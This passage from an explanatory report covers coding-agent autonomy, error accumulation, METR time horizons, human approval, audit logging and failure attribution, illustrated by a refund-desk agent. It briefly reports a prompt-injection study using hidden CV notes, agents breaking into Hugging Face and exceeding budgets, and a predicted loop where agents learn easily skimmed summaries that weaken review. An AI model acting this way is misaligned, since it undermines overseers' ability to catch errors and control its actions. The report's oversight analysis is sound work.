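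Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* gives a scale for coding agents that includes an axis for orchestration. At the low end, one agent works on one thing. In the middle, several agents work in isolation, perhaps towards different goals. At the high end, an orchestrator keeps work from a queue running continuously, and people step in only when something fails. The refund desk is low on this axis because it has a single agent. But if the shop feeds that agent requests all day and staff see only the escalated cases, the staff are in much the same position as people at the high end.

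For the refund desk, the first scale is more informative, because the main risk is that nobody confirms the payments. Osmani's axis is more useful for estimating the supervisor's workload, since someone who can confirm every payment by one agent probably can't do so for twenty. Neither scale measures how capable the agent is. Morris and colleagues (2024) also treat autonomy as something deployers choose separately from capability.

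### How errors add up over a run

Let p be the chance that one step succeeds. If the steps are independent and a single failure ruins the run, the chance that all n steps succeed is

pⁿ

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, an agent completes all six steps of a refund 94% of the time, but a hundred steps only 37% of the time. To have a 99% chance of completing a hundred steps, it could make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

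Checking helps a great deal. If the agent, a program or a person catches and repairs a share c of the errors, the formula becomes

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ⁿ

With p = 0.99 and c = 0.9, one step in a thousand goes wrong and is not corrected, and the chance of completing a hundred steps rises from 37% to about 90%.

Real steps are rarely independent, though. Some tasks are harder than others, and errors cluster in the hard ones. Suppose an agent never fails on half of its tasks and fails 2% of the steps in the other half. Its average failure rate is still 1% per step, but it completes about 57% of its hundred-step tasks, instead of the 37% it would complete if every task had that average rate.

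The results on *OSWorld 2.0*, the test of long desktop tasks, show how large this effect can be. Claude Fable 5.1 had a partial score of 77.9%, and the graders check an average of 27 points per task. If the points were independent, the model would complete roughly one task in a thousand, but it completed 41.7% of the tasks.

Dependence can also make long runs worse than the formula predicts. An agent that misreads the refund window at the third step may carry the mistake into every later decision. Its context also fills up as it works, so an error rate measured on short runs may understate the rate on long ones, as it would have for the web agents that lost track of their goals.

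The catch rate has the same problem. If the agent checks a payment against its own misreading of the policy, the two will agree. Some errors also can't be repaired once caught, such as a message that has already reached the customer.

### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures task difficulty, and an agent usually finishes the tasks several times faster than a person.

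METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how its researchers calculate the figure.

1. They pay skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and average the times of the successful attempts. For some tasks they rely on estimates.
2. They run the agent six times on each task.
3. They fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
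4. They read off the time at which the curve crosses 50%, and do the same for 80%.

The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizons have grown quickly:

| Model | Reported | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | nearly 5 hours |
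| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week |

The last figure comes from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal gives a recent doubling time of about 3.6 months. The original trend, from 2019 to 2025, had a doubling time of about seven months.

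The growth in time horizons is better established than the individual values. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks hard enough to test the model. In January, METR (2026) had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it later warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, but their human completion times are also mostly estimates.

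ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons moved up or down by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were off by the typical difference between two people.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

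### From half the time to nearly always

A shop would not let an agent pay refunds if it got half of them wrong. The 50% horizon says little about what the agent can do with 99% reliability, because that depends on the steepness of the curve. Take two invented agents with the same 50% horizon:

| Chance of success | Agent A (β = 2) | Agent B (β = 0.86) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
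| 80% | 20 hours | 8 hours |
| 99% | 4 hours | 12 minutes |

Even these 99% figures assume that the curve keeps its shape for very easy tasks, where a single faulty test can distort the result. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, partly for this reason and partly because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same. Even if they do, the growth rate can't be used to work out how short the 99% horizon is today.

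Running the same task repeatedly gives more direct evidence of reliability. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent run, the chance of at least one success in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance that all k runs succeed is pᵏ. With p = 0.9 and k = 8, these are almost 100% and 43%. The chance of at least one success is a suitable measure for mathematical proofs, where a checker can pick out a correct attempt, but refunds call for the chance that all runs succeed, because each customer gets only one run.

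When an agent has succeeded in c out of n test runs, a standard estimate of the chance that k runs all succeed is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain no failure:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. After five successes in six runs, the estimate for three runs is 10/20, or 50%.

METR also ran tasks repeatedly and found that GPT-5's reliability varied widely between them. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on each run, it would have succeeded six times out of six on fewer than 2% of the tasks. Trying again would therefore not have helped with many of its failures. A company that knew which tasks were in the reliable third could delegate those and keep the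 others.

However, six successes are weak evidence of high reliability. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time will pass all six runs more than half the time. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 independent runs without a failure. The refund desk could do that many runs in a simulated shop, but few companies could do them for a task that takes a week.

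### Checkable tasks and real work

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check, while most jobs are messier. The November update added open-ended tasks, including one in which models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal reports, however, that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the task, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it.

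AI companies' own work shows a similar gap. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its agents, under human direction, could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A second *Research acceleration* report (2026) followed in November. According to Udinmwen's summary of it, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

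Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used such internal data to estimate horizons at 80% success of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain because Naam derived the METR figures from another index of capability. Critics have also noted that the companies' data may include impossible tasks, which would shorten the real-world horizons. But the direction of the gap fits other evidence. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

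A manager at the refund desk can't infer much from an agent's time horizon of a work week. A refund takes a person only a few minutes, but the agent needs information about the shop and has to deal with customers who describe their problems badly. The shop would learn more by testing the agent on a few hundred of its own past requests.

### How much autonomy people allow

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of agents' autonomy in practice. It covered Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and about a million tool calls by other companies' agents that use Anthropic's models. One measure was the length of a turn, which begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

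The median turn length was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the decline was partly because the number of users doubled and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more limited work tasks.

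Turn length rose smoothly across model releases. Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. This is plausible, but turn length is a rough measure of autonomy because it also gets shorter when models are faster and longer when tasks are harder.

Users also supervised differently as they gained experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
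| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, so a new user who reads every request has little need to interrupt. Experienced users more often let the agent run and stop it when something looks wrong. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions with experience as a sign of active monitoring, but concedes that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which need more input.

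Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these stops). It is unknown whether it stopped at the right moments.

Among the other companies' agents, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible. Human involvement appeared lower for complex goals (67% of tool calls) than for minimal ones (87%). Claude classified the calls and sometimes marked human involvement where there was none, so the true shares of calls involving a person are probably lower.

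Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry them out. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to over a hundred. If experienced users interrupt 9% of turns and their prompts also lead to about ten actions each, they interrupt roughly once per hundred actions.

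Users who knew their subject delegated more. A novice's prompt typically led to five actions and an expert's to twelve. When a session had gone wrong, experts still reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. The pattern held within the same kinds of work, though a model judged both expertise and outcomes from the transcripts.

### Approval and its limits

There is a good case for having a person approve an agent's actions. Agents can do costly or irreversible things, and no test before deployment can cover every sequence of actions. A colleague at the refund desk may know something that isn't in the agent's context, such as that the customer phoned an hour ago to withdraw the request. Approval also makes somebody responsible for the payment, and some laws require human oversight of high-risk systems. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors also raises the success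 rate of a hundred-step run from 37% to 90%.

If the reviewer catches only 10% of errors, however, success rises to just 40%. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents push people towards such low detection rates, and that people get worse at supervising agents as they do it.

A user supervising an agent has a task to finish and must also judge whether each step is safe. The agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them. After many requests for permission, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. People also tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, especially if they see it before forming their own view.

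The longer-term part of the argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. A colleague who has approved the agent's refunds for a year may no longer remember the policy well enough to notice a wrong one. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers treat quick approvals as a sign of success and train on them, their agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would weaken scrutiny further.

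The evidence is stronger for the short-term problem than for the long-term one. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Alexey Grigorev made a similar mistake when he let his agent run the command that deleted his course platform.

The evidence cited for the loss of skill comes largely from studies of other kinds of automation, users' own accounts and early work on essay writing, which found weaker brain connectivity in people who used a language model. None of it measures whether people get worse at supervising agents after doing so for a year. The proposed training loop is also a prediction so far.

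Studies of approval fatigue in other fields also need some adapting before they apply to agents. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into hospital software, where repeated alerts tire clinicians, who can then dismiss a warning and carry on. The equivalent for a tired user of an agent is to click "approve", which accepts a request rather than ignoring a warning, though in both cases the person has stopped reading the messages.

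Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people notice when an agent has been manipulated to act against their interests. The 303 participants worked with an agent on realistic tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate, managing an inbox or reviewing code. The researchers had manipulated the agent in each of the nine scenarios. In one, a hidden note in a CV biased its recommendation. The participants didn't know the experiment was about security.

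Only 8.6% noticed that anything was wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack, although 75.3% had said they felt confident about recognising AI risks. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios because they concentrated on how the agent worked and overlooked what it produced. Habitually sceptical people noticed attacks at a 39.5% higher rate, but the base rate was so low that most of them were still deceived.

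This weakens the case for using human approval as a defence against prompt injection. It is weaker evidence about ordinary errors, because the attacks were designed to be hard to spot and nobody had asked the participants to look for them. A colleague whose job is to check refunds would probably do better. The experiment also can't show that skills decline, since it didn't follow participants over time.

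Anthropic agrees with Mitchell and colleagues on more than their conclusions suggest. Anthropic advises regulators against requiring approval of every action, because it adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and wants people to be able to step in when it matters. They mainly disagree about experienced users who approve actions automatically and interrupt more often. Anthropic sees a sensible change of strategy, while on Mitchell and colleagues' account these users may be gradually giving up oversight. Settling this would take a record of the errors those users missed, because counting interruptions isn't enough.

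### Making approval worth something

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections before proposing remedies. They respond to the suggestion that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns a page to read, while an agent requires authority to act. They think better explanations and logs would help, but that a tired person may not read them. They also doubt that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, partly because developers train models using people's ratings, which tend to favour fluent and agreeable output.

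Their first remedy is to ask people less often. Software can check whatever needs no judgement, such as whether a refund matches the authorised amount, and the agent can present related actions as one batch. At the refund desk, a colleague might then see only payments above €100 and cases where the policy is unclear.

When the agent refers a case to a colleague, the request should make the colleague think. The colleague could write down the amount they consider due before seeing the agent's figure, so that they do not start from the agent's answer. This takes almost as long as handling the case without an agent, so the shop would have to reserve it for large payments or a random sample.

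Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, apparently because people took the warnings as a sign of openness. The effective warnings interrupted the task and were easy to verify. A warning such as "Refund €120? The eligibility check authorised €108" gives the colleague a specific discrepancy to act on, while a general reminder that AI can make mistakes does not. Experience also helped. Over 90% of the participants who perceived the risks said afterwards that they had become more cautious, although they may not have behaved more cautiously later.

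The shop can also measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, or canaries, among the agent's requests. If the shop plants 40 wrong refunds in a month and the reviewer stops 10, the catch rate is 25%. If the reviewer also stopped 15 real errors, there were probably about 60 in total, and 45 went through. The estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. The shop must also ensure that it never pays the planted refunds. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may resent the surveillance, particularly if managers use the results to judge their performance.

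Other remedies change the reviewer's job. Reviewers can take breaks, swap tasks before their attention fades, and handle some refunds without the agent to keep their knowledge of the policy fresh. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers not benefit from the approvals they give. A reviewer who must clear 300 refunds a day to meet a target has little reason to examine any of them closely.

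## Explaining a run from its record

Explainability is the extent to which people can find out why a system behaved as it did. The term also covers the methods they use. For an agent, these methods usually start from the trace, the log of a run. Suppose the refund desk paid a customer €120 for opened headphones when the correct amount was €108. Several people may want that payment explained, for different reasons.

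To fix a fault, a developer needs to know where the run went wrong. A supervisor has to decide quickly whether to let the agent continue, so a short, reliable account of the current state is more useful than a complete one.

A person affected by a decision needs reasons they can contest. Le Fil IA's *Il faut d'urgence surveiller en temps réel les actions des agents d'IA* (2026), an automatically written French summary of an opinion piece in MIT Technology Review, gives the example of a bank adviser who confirms an agent's recommendation to refuse a mortgage application. The applicant would want to know which facts and rules led to the refusal. The bank or its regulator would need to know which agent recommended it and which adviser approved it.

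An investigator has to assign responsibility, often among several companies. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) considers an agent that exceeds its user's travel budget or buys something the user had ruled out. Who should pay depends on the authority the user gave the agent as well as on what it did. Looking only at the actions can also mislead. In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) argues that describing the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face as "going rogue" obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the break-in possible. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) cites Ezell and colleagues, who want investigators to have documentation, access to the system and information about its tools, as well as activity logs.

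People can also accept an explanation for the wrong reason. Zhu and colleagues cite research by Han and colleagues (2023) in which laypeople's trust depended on how accurately an explanation represented the model, while experts' trust depended on how well it matched what they already knew. An experienced refund manager might accept a plausible explanation that the agent was careless and never check the policy the agent had read.

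### What a trace must hold

The Agentic AI Foundation, or AAIF, recommends recording a run as a tree of spans. A span is the record of one operation. The whole run is the root, the model calls and tool calls sit beneath it, and a subagent's work is a separate record linked to the first. In outline, the trace of the headphone refund might look like this:

```
Run 4471: refund request for order A-1047
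  0  model call, then tool call: identify customer
  1  model call, then tool call: look up order
  2  model call, then tool call: search refund policies
  3  model call, then tool call: issue refund, 12000 cents
  4  model call, then tool call: reply to customer
```

The run number keeps these entries apart from those of other customers whom the desk is serving at the same time. The outline reveals that the agent never checked eligibility, but not why it thought €120 was right. That takes more detail:

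| What to record | At the refund desk | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| The context at each step | The policy text that the model saw | Developer |
| Tool arguments and results | The search query, the document it returned, the amount paid | Developer, customer |
| Memory reads and writes | A stored note such as "skip the check" | Developer |
| Versions | The model, procedure, tool descriptions and settings in use that day | Developer, investigator |
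| The agent's identity | Which agent acted, and for whom | Investigator |
| Approvals and overrides | Which colleague confirmed the payment, and when | Supervisor, investigator |

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) calls for logging every model call, tool call, memory read or write and decision branch. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) also counts approvals and delegations as actions, and argues that the record must preserve their order because harm comes from a sequence of actions. For example, if a colleague approved a refund after the agent had paid it, the approval didn't authorise the payment.

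A trace can easily misrepresent the context the model saw. If the harness shortened the policy before passing it to the model, a trace containing the full document would wrongly suggest that the model had seen a restocking fee. Saving the exact context at every step avoids this but takes a lot of storage. With 8,000 tokens of fixed material and 2,000 more added at each step, the copies for sixty steps total about 4 million tokens. The harness can store fewer than 130,000 if it saves each piece of text once and lists which pieces the model saw at each step.

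Some actions don't appear in the harness's trace. When an agent runs a script, the trace may show only the command that started it. Gradient Flow's *Are Your AI Agents Flying Blind in Production?* recommends adding records from the operating system, which can show the programs, files and network connections that the script used. AgentSight, a research prototype, collects these records without changing the agent's code.

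Developers also need a common format to read traces from different products. OpenTelemetry is an open project that defines formats for the data programs emit about their own operation. In 2025, its *AI Agent Observability* reported that some agent frameworks produced their own records while others relied on outside tools. It argued for a shared format to keep companies from becoming dependent on one supplier. But a shared format helps only if systems record the data, and Zhu and colleagues report that few deployed systems keep detailed logs of intermediate states or of messages between agents.

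### Which version, which agent, whose approval

If the shop rewrites its refund procedure on Tuesday, a developer investigating a refund from Monday needs the earlier version. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms, 27 for running models and agents and 20 for delivering ordinary software. None of the platforms recorded by default an identifier derived from the content of an agent's full set-up, meaning its model, instructions, tools and settings.

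A content-based identity is a hash, a short code calculated from the content, so changing the content changes the code. A version number is only a label, and the content it refers to can change while the number stays the same. Sixteen of the 27 model and agent platforms keep fixed versions of this weaker kind. On Vercel, for example, a team-wide routing rule can change which model answers without creating a new version of the deployed agent.

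Azarang also looked for records of who had approved deploying an agent. Fourteen of the 27 platforms had none, and several recorded who requested a deployment but not who approved it. The most complete record was off by default, and customers could not recover it for the time it was off. An undocumented feature would count as missing in this survey, but a second round of grading, done without seeing the first round's grades, also found no platform with a content-based identity by default.

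Records of who approved individual tasks are often missing too. According to an opinion piece from Le Fil IA, researchers who examined the four most widely used agent frameworks found no lasting identifiers for agents and no record of which people had approved which tasks.

Identifying an agent is even harder from outside the company that runs it. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, found that none of seven common frameworks and protocols, including LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK and MCP, gives an agent an identity that another organisation can verify. In their design, each agent signs its requests with a private key, and its identifier is a hash of the matching public key. The agent's organisation also vouches for the approved model, tools and instructions. A bank could then check that the shop's refund agent was still running the approved set-up. They have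 tested the design only in a simulation.

Flanagan distinguishes identifying a piece of software from identifying one running copy of it. "Refund agent, version 12" might describe fifty copies, one of which has handed part of its work to a subagent. Even if the bank knows which copy sent a request, it still has to establish whether that copy had permission. Flanagan also warns that lasting identifiers could let companies link a person's separate activities, such as looking for a new job and managing an illness. A service may be able to verify that an agent has authority without knowing who granted it.

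### Keeping the record trustworthy

An investigator needs assurance that nobody has edited the log. One method is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function. If someone changes the amount in entry 3, the stored hashes no longer match from that point on. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so a copy of the latest hash has to be kept where that person can't change it. *Agent Flight Recorder* uses a blockchain for this, a shared ledger that no single party controls.

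A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it, or that the harness recorded everything. *Auditable Agents* (2026) therefore examines what happens when logs are missing, as well as what protects them from modification. It finds that the usual tools for observing agents don't protect the record or help assign responsibility.

More logging doesn't necessarily help the affected person. *When Agents Act Unwatched* notes that a user may not understand a complete trace, an outsider may not have access to it, and it may collect more data about staff and customers than the dispute requires. The paper distinguishes a trace from accountability evidence, which connects an action to the policy, the authority and the responsible person, and to a procedure that can change the outcome, such as an appeal.

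### Shapley values and the four-part pipeline

Traditional methods of explanation mostly deal with a single output. Feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to it, and a common way to calculate the scores comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. Let N be the set of n features and v(S) the model's output when only the features in S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

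φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The second bracket is the difference that i makes when it joins S. The first is a weight, which turns the sum into an average over all the orders in which the features could join.

Suppose a fraud filter gives an ordinary refund request a score of 10. A high amount alone raises the score to 30, a new account alone raises it to 20, and both together raise it to 60. The high amount adds 20 points if it is counted first and 40 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 30. The new account adds 10 or 30, so its value is 20. The two values add up to the full increase of 50.

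Zhu and colleagues argue that this method does not work for agents. An agent's perception, planning, reasoning and tool execution depend on one another, so most combinations of these parts are undefined or certain to fail. They also argue that the parts multiply one another's effects, whereas Shapley values require separate contributions. They did no experiment to test these claims.

The first half of the claim doesn't hold mathematically. If a pipeline of four parts works only when all four are present, v is 1 for the complete set and 0 for every other set. Each part then makes a difference only when it joins the other three. That case has a weight of 3! × 0! / 4! = 1/4, so each part scores 1/4. Counting a run that can't work as 0 leaves no value undefined, and four parts have only 16 combinations to evaluate. The parts don't have to act separately either, since the two fraud signals also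 reinforced each other.

Zhu and colleagues are right about the practical result, though. Four equal scores correctly show that the pipeline needs every part, but a developer can't use them to find which part broke.

The developer can get a better answer by correcting parts instead of removing them. Let v(S) now be 1 if correcting the parts in S would have made the failed run succeed, and 0 otherwise. If only the planning was faulty, planning scores 1 and the other three parts score 0. But if two parts score 1/2 each, the developer cannot tell from the scores whether both needed correcting or whether correcting either one would have been enough. Computing v also requires rerunning the agent with the corrected parts, and the results of those reruns are more informative than the scores.

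Feature attribution can also examine one step, by scoring how much each piece of context contributed to a tool call. For the headphone refund, it might show that one policy document largely determined the amount. Chaduvula and colleagues think such scores can help if they come with the actions that were available, the agent's state at the time and a way to connect the steps. Connecting the steps is difficult because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, an error in perception may limit the agent's reasoning two steps later but cause no visible failure until the seventh step. Explanations of different parts also come in different units, such as image regions for perception and logged actions for tools, so nobody can simply add them up.

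### Fifty airline runs

Chaduvula and colleagues compared feature attribution with an analysis of agents' traces. They first trained two small programs to sort job advertisements into IT and non-IT. They altered the advertisements slightly and checked whether the most influential words kept their ranking. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.86 for the simpler program and 0.61 for the other. Feature attribution can therefore be fairly stable on the kind of task it was designed for.

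The agent experiment used TAU-bench Airline, a set of 50 customer service tasks such as rebooking a flight, with OpenAI's o4-mini as the model. Another model, GPT-5, read each trace without being told whether the run had succeeded. It checked the run against six rubrics, or written criteria, and flagged each one the agent had violated.

| Rubric | Flagged in failed runs | Flagged in successful runs |
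|---|---|---|
| Keeps track of state | 53% | 19% |
| Follows the user's intent | 63% | 42% |
| Keeps to a coherent plan | 21% | 13% |
| Notices and recovers from errors | 68% | 68% |
| Chooses suitable tools | 26% | 29% |
| Calls tools correctly | 32% | 45% |

State tracking stood out because runs with a violation succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without one. Incorrect tool calls, however, were more common in successful runs than in failed ones. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that these errors were minor and recoverable, or that the agent made them while attempting more complex work.

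The percentages correspond to small counts, 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although another table in the same paper reports 22 failures and 28 successes. On the first set of counts, a difference this large would occur about 3% of the time if state tracking were unrelated to the outcome. With six independent rubrics, at least one would show a result this unlikely about 17% of the time by chance alone.

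According to the abstract, state-tracking violations reduce the probability of success by 49%, which is the relative difference between the two success rates. But the experiment didn't change how well the agent tracked state, so difficult tasks may have caused both the violations and the failures. The judge may also have marked a run more harshly when the trace showed it going badly. A second benchmark, with 33 web tasks, adds little evidence because only two runs succeeded.

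To connect the two methods, Chaduvula and colleagues described each airline run by six yes-or-no features, one for each rubric, and trained a simple model to predict success from them. Intent, state tracking and correct tool calls were the most influential features by Shapley-based score. These scores explain the simple model's predictions, but they can't show where a run failed because that model has no information about the order of events. This is a good reason not to diagnose single runs from such summaries, but it is weak evidence against feature attribution in general, because the experiment never applied the method to the agent's own decisions.

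### Finding the decisive step

Failure attribution is the search for the step that caused a run to fail. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines this as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure, and *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls it the decisive error step. If E is the set of steps with errors that contributed to the failure, the decisive step is

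t* = min E

In the headphone refund, the search at step 2 returned the shop's expired 2024 policy, which has no restocking fee. At step 3 the agent paid €120 without running an eligibility check, which would have given €108. Under the definition, step 2 is decisive if relying on the old policy counts as an error. But a developer may prefer to fix step 3, because a compulsory check would also catch other wrong amounts. The expired document could equally count as the shop's mistake rather than the agent's. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) acknowledges that such labels are often ambiguous and may require considerable expertise.

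Reading long traces by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have language models do it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes three strategies from the Who&When benchmark: a model can judge the whole trace at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly narrow the search to half of what remains. A newer system, AgentRx, has a model write rules that a correct run should satisfy and checks every step against them. At the refund desk, one rule might require an eligibility check before any payment.

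Accuracy varies widely between tests. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) compared its own system, AgentScope, with a plain model judge on a dataset called AgentErrata. *DeFA* (2026) used the text runs of a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro.

| Test | Method | Exact step found | Type of error identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentErrata | Plain model judge | 2–4% | 18–21% |
| AgentErrata | AgentScope | 28–31% | 42–46% |
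| Who&When Pro, text | Model judge, step by step | 66–72% | 24–28% |

On AgentErrata, showing the judge the correct solution didn't help it find the faulty step. The method in *DeFA*, which traces what each step drew on and what later depended on it, beat the step-by-step judge on Who&When Pro and identified the type of error in 34–41% of runs. In another test in that paper, its best accuracy in finding the exact step was 52.7%.

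The high scores on Who&When Pro may partly reflect how its creators produced the failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), they inserted a controlled error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This gave them 12,326 failed runs with known causes, which is much better than labelling the causes afterwards. But an error inserted into an otherwise sound run may be easier to spot than a natural one, and a natural failure may have several causes.

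Some other tests are small. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* uses 184 labelled failures, so a measured accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Model judges can also be expensive, since they may have to read hundreds of steps. *StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model only to convert the steps into numbers, and a smaller model then scores how anomalous each step is. The paper reports higher accuracy than model judges on Who&When, at much lower cost.

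A judge that narrowly misses the faulty step can still help a developer, who can quickly read the few steps around its guess. On Who&When Pro, the step-by-step judge came within three steps of the correct one in about 87% of runs. But it isn't accurate enough for assigning blame, because it picked the wrong agent in a quarter to a third of the runs. These methods also start from a run that has visibly failed, so nobody would think to apply them to a silent error.

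### Replaying a run with one step changed

A judge's answer is only a hypothesis. The developer can test it with a counterfactual, which means finding out what would have happened if one thing had been different.

1. Restore the context and the environment to their state just before the suspected step.
2. Change one thing, such as the policy that the search returned.
3. Let the agent continue from there.
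4. Repeat the replay many times, with and without the change, and compare the success rates.

A single replay proves little, because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. The effect of the change is

P(success | step changed) − P(success | step unchanged)

Suppose the agent pays the right amount in 1 of 20 unchanged replays and in 18 of 20 replays with the 2026 policy. The difference is 85 percentage points, so the old policy was almost certainly a cause. If replays that keep the old policy but add the eligibility check do equally well, the developer has two possible repairs and can make the easier one or both.

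The environment makes replay difficult. The harness can supply the recorded tool results as long as the agent repeats its original actions. Once the agent does something new, the trace contains no result for that action, so the developer needs a simulated shop with that day's data and a payment tool that moves no money. Replay also requires the original model and instructions, so the missing version records become a practical problem. If the provider has changed or withdrawn the model, the developer is testing a different agent.

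### The minimal explanation packet

Chaduvula and colleagues propose delivering an explanation together with the means to check it, in what they call a minimal explanation packet. It combines a readable explanation, the evidence behind it and some indication of its reliability. A packet for the headphone refund could contain the following:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Explanation | The agent relied on the 2024 policy, found no restocking fee and paid €120 without an eligibility check |
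| Evidence and context | The customer's request, the search query and result, the payment call, and the agent's state at each step |
| Verification | A flag for the missing check, and the replay results: 18 of 20 correct with the 2026 policy, 1 of 20 without |

The verification is the most valuable part. Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish stories that merely rationalise an outcome from explanations that offer testable evidence. A written explanation can be fluent and still not reflect what produced the behaviour, particularly if the agent wrote it. Replay results are firmer evidence. Rubric flags are weaker support than replay results because they come from a model's reading of the same trace.

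So far the packet is mainly a proposal. Chaduvula and colleagues used it to organise their own analysis, and their verification consisted of rubric flags and statistics. They recommend replay but didn't do it, and they note that Docent, the software they used to apply the rubrics, offers little support for it. They also didn't test whether packets help developers fix faults or supervisors make better decisions.

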